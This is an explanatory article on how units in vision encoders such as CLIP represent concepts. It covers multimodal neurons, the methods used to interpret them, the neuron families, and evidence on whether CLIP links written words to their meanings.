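# Units for words, grammar and abstract ideas inside vision encoders

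## What is a vision encoder, and when does one of its units stand for a concept?

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other systems use to search for, label or describe the image. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI announced in 2021 and trained to match pictures with their captions. Two months later, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that single neurons inside CLIP respond to the same subject in photographs, in drawings and as a written word. Other researchers have since described parts of vision encoders that respond to grammatical categories or to ideas such as death. These reports rely on different methods, and some methods can prove much more than others.

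### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both vectors to length one, so multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

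The training data are images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, describes the task as picking the text that belongs to a given image out of 32,768 randomly drawn snippets. A training batch is the same size, so the wrong answers for each image are the captions of the other images in the batch.

Write $x_j$ for the embedding of the j-th image in a batch of N pairs, and $y_j$ for the embedding of its caption. A later paper that reimplements the method, *Masked Autoencoding Does Not Help Natural Language Supervision at Scale* (2023), gives the image-to-text loss, the quantity that training drives down, in this form:

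$$L_{\text{image→text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_j^{\top}y_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(x_j^{\top}y_k/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image j. The loss is zero if that probability is 1 and grows as it shrinks. A second loss, text-to-image, runs the same comparison the other way, setting each caption against all N images, and the total is the average of the two:

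$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{image→text}} + L_{\text{text→image}}\right)$$

The temperature, τ, sets how much a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities. The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), started τ at 0.07 and let training adjust it, capping 1/τ at 100. A caption whose similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than a rival's gets about four times the rival's probability when τ is 0.07, and about 22,000 times when 1/τ reaches the cap (τ = 0.01).

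The encoder can lower the loss by representing any property of a picture that helps to separate its caption from 32,767 others, such as the breed of a dog, the identity of a politician or the wording of a sign. The loss has no term for objects or shapes.

This set-up can classify images without further training. To sort photographs into dogs and cats, a user passes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" through the text encoder and gives each photograph the label whose embedding is closer to its own. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies names for the categories but no labelled examples. The label embeddings in effect serve as the weights of a classifier. On ImageNet, a standard test of photographs in 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues' best model labelled 76.2% of the images correctly this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that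 ordinary classifiers train on. The results change with the wording of the labels, and OpenAI concedes that finding a good wording can take trial and error.

Self-supervised encoders learn from images alone. MAE hides most of an image and learns to fill in the missing parts, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn, among other things, to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. These networks receive words only as pixels in an image, not as captions.

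### What is inside the encoder

OpenAI built CLIP's image encoder in two designs. The older one, the ResNet, is a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the output of the layer below, and each filter produces a map of where in the image its pattern occurs. Researchers usually treat each map, called a channel, as one neuron. An extra layer at the top of CLIP's ResNets pools the maps into a single vector. Goh and colleagues mostly studied the last convolutional layer before that pooling, in a mid-sized ResNet called RN50-x4.

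The newer design, the vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a vector. *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) studies a common version in which each vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 blocks. In each block, a set of attention heads first moves information between patches. For every patch, a head computes how much weight to give each of the others and mixes in their contents accordingly. A feed-forward layer then works on each patch separately. It widens the patch's vector from 768 to 3,072 entries, applies a nonlinear function and narrows the vector again. The 3,072 entries in the middle are the feed-forward neurons.

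The blocks also process one more vector, the class token, alongside the patches. It doesn't correspond to any part of the image. CLIP applies a linear step to its final state and uses the result as the image's embedding. The class token seems to gather most of its information from the patches in the late layers. When Ghiasi and colleagues kept it apart from the patches in the first 11 layers of a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 78.6%. So through most of the network's layers, the information extracted from an image stays with the patches it came from.

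### Four candidates for a unit

A neuron is the obvious candidate for a unit that stands for a concept. In a ResNet, a neuron is one channel, and in a transformer it is one feed-forward entry. It is easy to find and to refer to by number.

A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons. If each neuron is one axis of a space, a layer's state is a point in that space, and a concept may lie along a slanted line instead of an axis. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but Goh and colleagues found no San Francisco neuron, according to OpenAI's summary of their work. They suspected that the information lies along a direction or in some more complicated shape.

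An attention head is a larger part of the encoder. Each block adds its output to a running total, so researchers can isolate one head's contribution to the final embedding and check whether it has a theme, such as colour or written text.

A sparse feature comes from a second network, the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each of the encoder's activity patterns from a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will have one meaning, even where each neuron has several. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), for example, applies the technique to CLIP.

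*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and foxes, and also to the bodies of cars. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and its firing alone does not show which of them is in the picture. The likely cause is that the network has more concepts to store than neurons to store them in. Ghiasi and colleagues give the same explanation for why they could interpret the 3,072 feed-forward neurons but not the narrower vectors inside the attention layers.

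Polysemantic neurons are easy to confuse with multimodal ones, since both respond to pictures that look nothing alike. A neuron that fires for the outside of a grocery store and for its shelves is responding to two facets of one subject, whereas a polysemantic neuron might fire for cats and cars, which have no apparent connection. The distinction depends on human judgement about meaning, and some of CLIP's neurons are hard to classify.

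### How researchers find out what a unit responds to

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the encoder and look at the ones that activate the unit most strongly. A varied set of real images can reveal facets of the unit that nobody thought to test. But the top images show only the extreme end of the unit's range, and weaker activations are far more common. Goh and colleagues found a neuron for East Africa whose strongest images showed flags, country names and other national symbols, while its medium activations seemed to be mostly about the ethnicity of the people shown. They found the second pattern, which the top images alone would not have revealed, by dividing the neuron's range into equal steps, sampling images from each step, and having a person label them without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron.

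Even that procedure leaves a gap. It estimates how often the concept is present when the neuron fires at a given level, but not how often the neuron stays quiet when the concept is present. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, make this complaint about most human evaluations of neuron descriptions, which ask raters only whether a description fits the top images. They propose a stricter measure, the correlation between activation and concept over every image in the collection:

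$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here D is the collection, $a_i$ is the unit's activation on image i, $c_i$ records whether the concept is present, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. A high score requires the unit's activation to be high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Paying people to label every image for one neuron and one description would cost about $600, and the raters hired by Oikarinen and colleagues made errors on about 13% of judgements. For a concept present in one image out of a thousand, that error rate produces about 130 false positives for each true positive. Choosing informative images and pooling the ratings statistically cut the study's total cost from a projected $108,000 to $720. Most claims about units in vision encoders predate this kind of test.

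Feature visualization builds an image instead of searching for one. Starting from random noise, an algorithm changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. If a unit's top photographs all show dogs on grass, an optimised image may reveal whether the unit responds to the fur or the grass. Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the unit but is meaningless to people, so researchers add constraints that favour smoother or more natural pictures. The stronger the constraint, the harder it is to tell what came from the network and what came from the constraint. Goh and colleagues steered their images towards chosen themes such as faces or text, which brings out one facet of a unit at a time but means that a face in the result is partly due to the steering. They also struggled to make the method work on the largest CLIP models, for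 reasons they could not identify.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks designed to make feature visualization misleading. They added a small circuit to an image classifier so that a unit responded to feathers in natural photographs while its visualization showed a donut. Doing this to the whole last layer reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. CLIP presumably contains no such circuits, so a second finding is more relevant here: ordinary networks process optimised images largely along different paths from natural ones. Visualizations are therefore a good source of guesses about what a unit responds to, but other methods have to check those guesses. Visualizations also remain noisy, which is partly why *LINE* (2026) avoids gradient-based optimisation and instead searches for descriptions of a neuron and generates images from them.

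An encoder that may be able to read can be given a more specialised test. Goh and colleagues drew English dictionary words as plain images, fed them to CLIP and listed the words that activated each neuron most. Because the images contain no objects, a strong response must come from the writing, but not necessarily from its meaning. Some of CLIP's neurons track spelling, including one for the ending "-ing" whose response seems to depend on how many letters separate a string from its target. To show that a neuron responds to meaning, the list must include related words that look different, such as "yellow", "banana" and "lemon", which all activate a neuron for the colour yellow. Even then, the list alone doesn't show whether the neuron responds to the things the words name.

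All these methods record what accompanies a unit's activity, while intervening on the unit tests what that activity does. Goh and colleagues worked out which vision neurons should make an image match sentences such as "I feel jealous" more closely. They then artificially raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion while the encoder processed a blank image, and the match with the corresponding emotion word increased. This is good evidence that the neuron contributes to the concept at the output. It does not show that the encoder depends on that neuron for real photographs, because other neurons may have the same effect there and the artificial activation may lie outside the range that real images produce. Switching a unit off and measuring what the encoder can no longer do comes closer to testing dependence.

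The evidence that a unit stands for a concept is strongest when several of these methods show that it fires for different depictions of the concept, does not fire otherwise, and changes the output in the expected way. Few units in the literature have passed all of these tests.

### Concept cells and grandmother cells

The word "multimodal" came to CLIP from neuroscience. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from neurons in eight epilepsy patients. Surgeons had placed electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to locate the source of their seizures. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, the team showed three to eight new variants of each picture that had set off a response.

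A unit here means a single cell, or a few cells that one wire picked up together. Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One unit fired for all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, out of 87 pictures shown. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and the letters of her name. Eight units responded to both an individual and that individual's written name, but to no other name. One patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a unit in that patient's hippocampus responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". This suggests that such units respond to what the patient thinks a picture shows.

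Researchers later named these neurons concept cells because they seem to represent what a stimulus means (*Perceptual and contextual awareness*). Some also respond to spoken names, which no part of CLIP's vision encoder could do.

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to one familiar person, such as one's grandmother, and to nothing else. The term goes back to the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin in the 1960s. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that they had found such cells, for three reasons. Some of their units responded to more than one individual, and half an hour of testing covers a tiny part of what a person can recognise. Also, if each cell responded to only one of the thousands of things a patient knows, a set of 94 pictures would rarely include the right one. The team found responsive cells easily, so each cell probably responds to more than the pictures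 revealed. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* nevertheless counts findings of this kind as evidence that the brain does use grandmother cells. Much of the disagreement is about how exclusive a cell's responses must be for it to count as one.

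Goh and colleagues saw the same spread in CLIP, whose neurons, including the one for Spider-Man, also fire for associated things. They therefore avoided the term "grandmother neuron", and were wary of "concept neuron" because people might read too much into it. They preferred to think of these neurons as visual versions of the topics used in text analysis, which group things that tend to appear in the same context. For example, their neuron for morning also fires, more weakly, for pictures of breakfast.

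## Which concepts have their own neurons in CLIP?

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the first multimodal neuron in CLIP while looking through the images that activated each neuron most strongly. It fires for pictures of spiders, for the rendered word "spider" and for Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. It also responds to Peter Parker, the hero's civilian identity, and to characters from half a century of Spider-Man films and comics. Goh and colleagues contrast it with a person detector in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. That detector fires for photographs of faces but barely for drawings of faces or for text.

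The team then surveyed the final convolutional layer in four CLIP models, mainly RN50-x4, where the layer has about 2,560 neurons. For each neuron, they looked at feature visualizations and at the images and rendered English words that activated it most. They checked a sample of 50 neurons by hand to estimate how much of the layer they could interpret. They judged 76% of the sample interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic, though each facet made sense on its own, and the team could not yet interpret the remaining 6%.

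Some of the polysemantic neurons respond to combinations of subjects that may not be random. One fires for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their opening letters. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined" and suggest that the overlap may be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet distinguish the words, though they have not ruled out coincidence.

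### The families

The team sorted the neurons into families by hand, and chose each neuron's name after looking at hundreds of images that activated it. They studied the person, region and emotion families most closely. The table lists most of the other families, with neuron numbers where OpenAI's summary gives them.

| Family | What its neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| Religions | The symbols, imagery, buildings and texts of one religion |
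| Brands | The identity of one brand |
| Art styles | The way someone drew, rendered or photographed an image (neurons 75, 122 and 587) |
| Counting | Several copies of the same person or thing, with different neurons for different numbers (17, 202 and 310) |
| Time | Clues to a day, month, season, year or era |
| Colours | Objects of one colour |
| Holidays | A holiday's name, decorations and customs |
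| Fictional universes | Characters and ideas from one fictional world, such as *Star Wars* |
| Personal traits | Gender, age and facial features such as moustaches |
| Image features | Ordinary objects, but also watermarks and "bunny ears" made behind someone's head |

A further family holds abstract concepts that fit nowhere else, and a few typographic neurons track spelling more than meaning.

**People.** The neuron for Jesus fires for crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him and his written name. Only a few people have their own neuron. CLIP represents most of the others it can recognise through a combination of neurons, often ones for related subjects. For example, there is no Jennifer Aniston neuron, but a neuron for the television series *Friends* fires for her. Which people get a neuron varies between models and depends partly on chance. How often a person appears in the training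 data seems to matter, as does how strongly others react to that person. Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, and they think data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well.

**Regions.** A region neuron responds to the names of countries and cities, local architecture, clothing, wildlife, public figures and the faces of the region's most common ethnic group. Many of these neurons also fire for the matching part of a world map, even an unlabeled one. The regions range from the Northern Hemisphere to the West Coast of the United States. A neuron for a large region doesn't always respond to the places within it. The United States neuron generally doesn't fire for places that the West Coast neuron covers, although the Europe neuron does fire for the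 names of European cities.

To estimate how common region neurons are, the team took the five rendered words that activated each neuron most and counted the geographic names among them. All five were geographic for 64 neurons in RN50-x4, or 2.5% of the layer. That count misses neurons that respond to words that only imply a location, such as "hockey" for Canada, so the team grouped the neurons by their number of geographic words and estimated what share of each group was really regional. This gave about 4% of the layer, or perhaps 8% on a looser definition. The estimate is uncertain because some neurons mix geography with another subject, such as an entrepreneurship neuron that also fires for California on a map.

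CLIP's region neurons cover the world unevenly. Every model the team examined has an Australia neuron, but some have no neuron for the United Kingdom and seem to group it with Europe. RN50-x4 has neurons for three parts of Africa, more than the team had expected, but these make up only about 4% of its region neurons, while Africa has about 15% of the world's people. Some neurons also link places to stereotypes, including an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America.

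**Emotions.** Dozens of neurons respond to emotional cues. The happiness neuron fires for smiles and for words like "joy". The surprise neuron fires even when most of the face is hidden, and also for the text "OMG!". Others respond to scenes, such as the creativity neuron, which fires for art studios. These responses don't mean that CLIP can tell what someone feels. Goh and colleagues point out that facial expressions are an unreliable guide to emotion, and that a picture containing the word "sad" may not show a sad person.

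One neuron in this group responds to a category of mental states. It fires most strongly for words such as "depression", "therapy" and "psycho", and more weakly for drugs and for faces that look sad or stressed. The team named it the "mental illness" neuron, which fits its strongest responses better than its weaker ones, which seem to be about ordinary sadness.

### The Donald Trump neuron

The team examined the Trump neuron most closely. As with the East Africa neuron, they labelled images from across its range by hand, about 650 in all, and plotted the share of each category at each level of activation. They measured activation in standard deviations from zero. A value of 30 would be practically impossible if activations followed a bell curve, but their distribution has much thicker tails. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. They included photographs,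 caricatures, effigies and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats.

In a second experiment, the team searched Google Images for public figures "giving a speech at a microphone" and kept the photographs that clearly showed the person's face. Using the same setting for everyone makes it less likely that the neuron is responding to podiums or crowds. Photographs of Trump produced the strongest responses, and photographs of close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon produced weaker ones. Goh and colleagues describe the neuron as a landscape of associations with Trump as the tallest peak, which fits their comparison of such neurons to topics in text analysis. A weak response may mean that the picture shows someone who often appears in the news with Trump.

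Some images push the Trump neuron below zero, including pictures of Martin Luther King Jr., rainbow flags and the video game *Fortnite*. The original sample contained only four images related to Black or gay rights, so the team searched for 20 more, most of which produced values roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. The team measured these values before the network applies its ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The pooling layer therefore receives the same zero from this neuron for a rainbow flag as for any other picture that doesn't activate it. The negative values reflect something the neuron has learned, but they don't reach the final embedding.

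### Why the plot shows precision and not recall

The plot of the 650 images shows precision, or how likely a picture is to be about Trump when the neuron fires at a certain level. It cannot show recall, or how likely the neuron is to fire strongly when a picture is about Trump, because almost all images produce activations near zero.

Suppose a collection of a million images includes 1,000 of Trump, and the neuron fires strongly for 100 of those and for nothing else. Its precision is perfect, but it misses the other 900. Those 900 have activations close to zero, as do the 999,000 unrelated images, so they would make up less than 0.1% of the images in that part of the plot and be invisible there.

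The search for named people partly fills this gap, since it starts from pictures of Trump and measures how the neuron responds. But those pictures came from a popular search engine and all showed a clear face, so they may be easier to recognize than the pictures of Trump in CLIP's training data.

A wrong label can also have perfect precision. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron for pets and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires only for the dogs and the cat. All three are animals, so the label "animal" scores as well as "pet", even though the neuron doesn't fire for the other three animals. (The paper calls this score recall, because it treats the label as a prediction of when the neuron will fire. Goh and colleagues call it precision.) Only five of the 18 evaluation metrics that Oikarinen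 and colleagues tested reliably detected labels that were too broad or too narrow. Correlation was one of the five, but checking only the strongest activations failed.

### How neurons combine to match a sentence

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, so the network has to represent some emotions with combinations of neurons. To find these combinations, Goh and colleagues needed to know how much each vision neuron adds to the match between an image and a sentence.

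The difficulty is the pooling layer between the neurons and the image's embedding. Let $x_i$ be the vector of neuron activations at position i in the image. Pooling turns these vectors into a single output:

$$y = W_o W_v \sum_i A_i x_i$$

The weights $A_i$ add up to 1 and depend on the image, while $W_o$ and $W_v$ are fixed matrices. If the activations were the same at every position, the weighted average would equal that common vector, $x_{\text{img}}$, whatever the weights were. The output would then be a fixed matrix times the neuron activations. Comparing it with the text embedding $x_{\text{text}}$ gives a score, or logit, of this form:

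$$\text{logit} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top} W x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

The numerator is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the image when the text is fixed, and vice versa. For any sentence, the vector $W x_{\text{text}}$ contains one number per neuron, which estimates how much that neuron's activity counts towards a match.

Real images are not uniform, and Goh and colleagues themselves call the approximation "somewhat extreme". Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, later worked with the exact sum:

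$$M(I) = \sum_{n}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} a_i^{h}(I)\, z_{i,n}\, w^{n,h}$$

Here M(I) is the embedding of image I, $z_{i,n}$ is the value of neuron n at position i, $a_i^h(I)$ is the weight that attention head h in the pooling layer gives that position, and $w^{n,h}$ is a fixed vector for each pair of neuron and head. A neuron can therefore contribute different things through different heads. In a larger model, RN50x16, one neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head is largest for clothing with butterflies on it.

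Bu and Gandelsman also tested a simplification close to the bilinear one. When they allowed each neuron to move the embedding along only one direction, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. Accuracy did not fall when they allowed one direction for each pair of neuron and head. One fixed direction per neuron therefore preserves most, but not all, of what the network uses for this task.

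For the emotions, Goh and colleagues took words from a "feeling wheel", a chart that therapists use, and put each into three sentences, such as "i am feeling {emotion}". They computed $W x_{\text{text}}$ for each sentence, then used sparse logistic regression, which favours solutions with few non-zero weights, to find the neurons that best distinguished the emotion words. They then removed by hand some neurons that respond to pairs of letters or words.

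The results read like short sums:

- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick
- surprised = celebration + shock

Some neurons that contribute to an emotion do not represent emotions. For example, a lightning neuron contributes to "powerful", and a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012 contributes to "embarrassed".

The team's blank-image test raised only the top neuron for each emotion, so it supports the largest term in each sum but doesn't test whether success and grumpiness together match "jealous" better than either does alone. The regression chose neurons that separate one emotion word from the others on the list, so a sum may leave out whatever all the emotions share.

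When the team compressed all the emotion vectors to two factors, they roughly recovered two dimensions that psychologists use to describe moods, pleasantness and intensity. Seven factors came close to a familiar list of basic emotions, with a group related to affection in place of disgust. The vectors come from sentences and fixed weights, without any images, so their resemblance to psychology may come as much from the text encoder, which learned from how people write about feelings, as from the vision neurons.

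### Classifying ImageNet with three neurons per class

To study how neurons combine to classify objects, Goh and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's neurons to sort ImageNet photographs into their 1,000 categories, forcing most of its weights to zero. The classifier used an average of only three neurons per category. The correct category was among its five best guesses for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

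That is poor for an image classifier, but there are few enough weights to read them all. A bird neuron counts as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, a string instrument neuron for violins and banjos, and a dog neuron for huskies and cocker spaniels. Other groupings are less conventional, such as a cluster of water-related categories.

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, with huskies under dogs and dogs under mammals. CLIP's neurons roughly reproduce parts of this hierarchy, although CLIP wasn't given it during training. Goh and colleagues suggest that such hierarchies may be a universal feature of learning systems. The probe is weak evidence for this, because training a classifier with so few weights strongly favors neurons that are useful for many related categories at once. It does show that some individual neurons carry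 enough information to narrow down what is in a photograph.

### What later studies imply for the 76% figure

For about three-quarters of the sampled neurons, people checking by hand found a theme in the images that activated the neuron most strongly. They did not measure how well the theme predicts the neuron's activity on other images, and later studies suggest that the prediction is often poor.

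Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with online workers and nine networks, including a CLIP ResNet-50. Each worker saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then decided which of two new images activated it more. The workers were right about 80% of the time when the new images were also extreme cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the new images came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. They did little better than chance when feature visualizations were their only guide.

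In both CLIP models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, though, units in later layers were easier to interpret than units in earlier ones, which was not true of most of the other networks. Goh and colleagues surveyed only the last convolutional layer, so their figure probably describes the part of CLIP's ResNets that is easiest to interpret.

Weaker activations matter because they account for most of a neuron's effect on the model's output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of an ImageNet classifier one at a time and measured how the output changed for each of 50,000 images. The 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for about 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 100 for about 1.5%. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Someone who saw only its top images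 would have called it a snow neuron and counted it as interpretable.

In the crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues, even the best method for producing one-concept labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2 between label and activation. Both studies used networks trained on ImageNet labels, and one-concept labels may fit CLIP's neurons better or worse. Goh and colleagues sampled the full range of activation for a handful of neurons, including the Trump neuron, but relied on the strongest responses for most of the layer.

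The labelling method can also affect how abstract a neuron appears. *CLIP-Dissect*, which uses CLIP to choose labels automatically, gave neurons in an ImageNet classifier labels such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". According to *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an older method that compares activations with labelled regions of images tended to find concrete concepts in the same network. An abstract label is therefore weak evidence that a neuron responds to an abstract concept, unless someone has tested the label on new images.

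In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) ran such a test on a smaller CLIP model, in the same layer that Goh and colleagues studied. They used GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, to label 512 neurons. An older labelling method had described 168 of these as "text", whereas GPT-4V often named a particular word or subject. The team then generated pictures of each labelled concept and of closely related things, and calculated how often the neuron responded more strongly to the concept. A neuron labelled "nfl team merchandise" responded more strongly to such merchandise than to similar items, including tennis outfits, in 98.4% of comparisons.

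This is good evidence that some of CLIP's neurons are quite specific. But before asking GPT-4V for a label, Hoang and colleagues kept only the top images that most resembled one another, which removes the images that would reveal a second, unrelated subject. A polysemantic neuron could therefore still score highly, so the study can't be used to check the estimate that 18% of neurons are polysemantic.

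## Does CLIP understand the words it reads in a picture?

A network can process writing in a picture to different depths. It may detect only that writing is present, or which script it is in. It may also recognise the spelling, distinguishing "torch" from "touch". Or it may link the word to a meaning, so that it represents an image of the letters "torch" similarly to images of torches. CLIP recognises spelling well but links words to their meanings only partially, and it seems barely able to read scripts other than the Latin alphabet.

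### Neurons that track spelling

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes typographic neurons, including one for "-ing" that seems to fire less as a string's edit distance from its target grows. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another, so "raptor" is two edits away from "actor". The neuron also responds to rotated text and to letters of other sizes, so it isn't matching a fixed pattern of pixels. Goh and colleagues suspect that such neurons help CLIP represent words it can't fully read, much as a child spells out an unfamiliar word.

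Spelling may also explain conjoined neurons, such as the one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip. The team also found a neuron for Christmas and "ass", and one for actors and velociraptors. If these neurons aren't left over from early training, CLIP may still confuse the words under some conditions, such as very large type, or storing them together may save space.

This could still be a coincidence. Every subject has many facets, so among thousands of neurons, some will respond to two unrelated subjects that share a facet by chance. One could check whether the subjects of polysemantic neurons share more letters than random pairs of subjects do, but Goh and colleagues gave only examples.

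Tests with meaningless strings provide better evidence that CLIP can spell. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) generated 20,000 strings of three to eight random letters and drew each one as an image. For each image, CLIP had to pick the matching string from all 20,000, which were given to its text encoder as typed text. It was right 61.8% of the time, compared with 0.005% for guessing. With 20,000 real English words, its accuracy was 76.4%.

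CLIP had probably never seen most of the random strings, so it must be able to represent new combinations of letters. It may do better on real words because they are familiar, but part of the gap could be because random strings of three or four letters are easy to confuse with one another.

### Word embeddings made from pictures

Language researchers have long represented words as vectors, learned from which words appear near each other in text. Words with related uses end up with similar vectors. Goh and colleagues made vectors of this kind using only CLIP's vision side:

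1. Draw the word as a plain image.
2. Run the image through the encoder and record the activations.
3. Do the same for 10,000 English words and take the average.
4. Subtract that average from the activations for the word.

If r(w) is the image of word w, f is the encoder and V is the set of 10,000 words, the image-based word embedding is:

$$e(w) = f(r(w)) - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V} f(r(v))$$

The subtraction matters because all the images show black letters on a white background, and this shared appearance dominates the activations. For one pair of words, the team measured a cosine similarity of about 0.98 before subtracting the average. The subtraction removes most of the signal that text is present and leaves what distinguishes one word from another.

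The team compared the nearest neighbours of a few words with those in an older set of embeddings learned from text. The first five of each were:

| Word | Embeddings learned from text | CLIP's image-based embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| France | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Italy, Greece | French, Francis, Paris, Les, Des |
| Jesus | God, Sati, Christ, Satan, Indra | Christ, God, Bible, Gods, Praise |
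| Xbox | Amiga, Playstation, Msx, Ipod, Sega | Xbox, Gaming, Nintendo, Playstation, Console |

The older embeddings mostly return other things of the same kind, such as countries for "France". CLIP returns things associated with France, which fits the team's view of CLIP's neurons as topics. Spelling still influences CLIP's results, which include "Francis", a word that has little to do with France. Further down the lists are "Pairs", an anagram of "Paris", and "Lightbox", which shares "box" with "Xbox".

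Embeddings learned from text are famous for arithmetic such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Goh and colleagues found that this sometimes works with CLIP's image-based embeddings too, but only after they masked typographic neurons such as the "-ing" detector. Presumably, subtracting "man" and adding "woman" also changes the spelling part of the vector, so that part doesn't match "queen". The team didn't report how often the arithmetic succeeds.

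A few chosen examples can't show how strongly CLIP links written words to their meanings. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*. In a small CLIP model, the ten nearest neighbours of a word such as "torch" included a word one letter away, such as "touch", 85% of the time, but a synonym, such as "flashlight", only 20% of the time. For a small version of SigLIP 2, a newer encoder that also learns from captions, the figures were 95% and 6%.

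### Matching written words to pictures

If CLIP links a written word to its meaning, its representation of an image of the word "playground" should be similar to its representations of playground photographs. Materzyńska and colleagues tested this using only the image encoder. They made an image of each category name in a dataset, then labeled each photograph with the name whose image had the most similar representation.

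This method correctly labelled 15.6% of photographs in Places365, a collection of 365 kinds of scene, and 10.6% in ImageNet. Guessing would give about 0.3% and 0.1%. With typed names and the text encoder, the same model reached 37.3% and 56.7%. The image encoder therefore connects written words with what they name, though much less reliably than the two encoders do together.

Some of these matches may depend only on spelling. A photograph of a bakery may include a sign that says "bakery", and the encoder could match the sign to the drawn word without having learned anything about bread. Matching by spelling would help more with places than with ImageNet's many animals, and CLIP did come closer to its usual accuracy on places. Materzyńska and colleagues don't report removing photographs that contained writing.

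Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with whole captions in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*. They assembled 3,000 sets, each with a typed caption, a picture of what it describes and an image of the caption's words. Their CLIP models matched more than 70% of the images of words to the right typed caption, but only about 10% to the right picture. A larger model matched about 20% to the right picture.

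Park and colleagues suggest that CLIP may recognise a few words in a rendered caption without representing what the whole caption means. They also point out that CLIP is trained to compare images with captions, not with other images. A low score could therefore partly reflect how CLIP arranges different kinds of image, not only a failure to understand the words.

The abilities also develop at different times. When Park and colleagues tested their models throughout training, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily from the start. The ability to match rendered captions to typed ones appeared abruptly after about 200 million training examples, and the ability to match rendered captions to pictures came later still. Across 114 public CLIP-type models, the ability to read also appeared abruptly, at a zero-shot accuracy of around 40%.

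### Sentences that describe nothing visible

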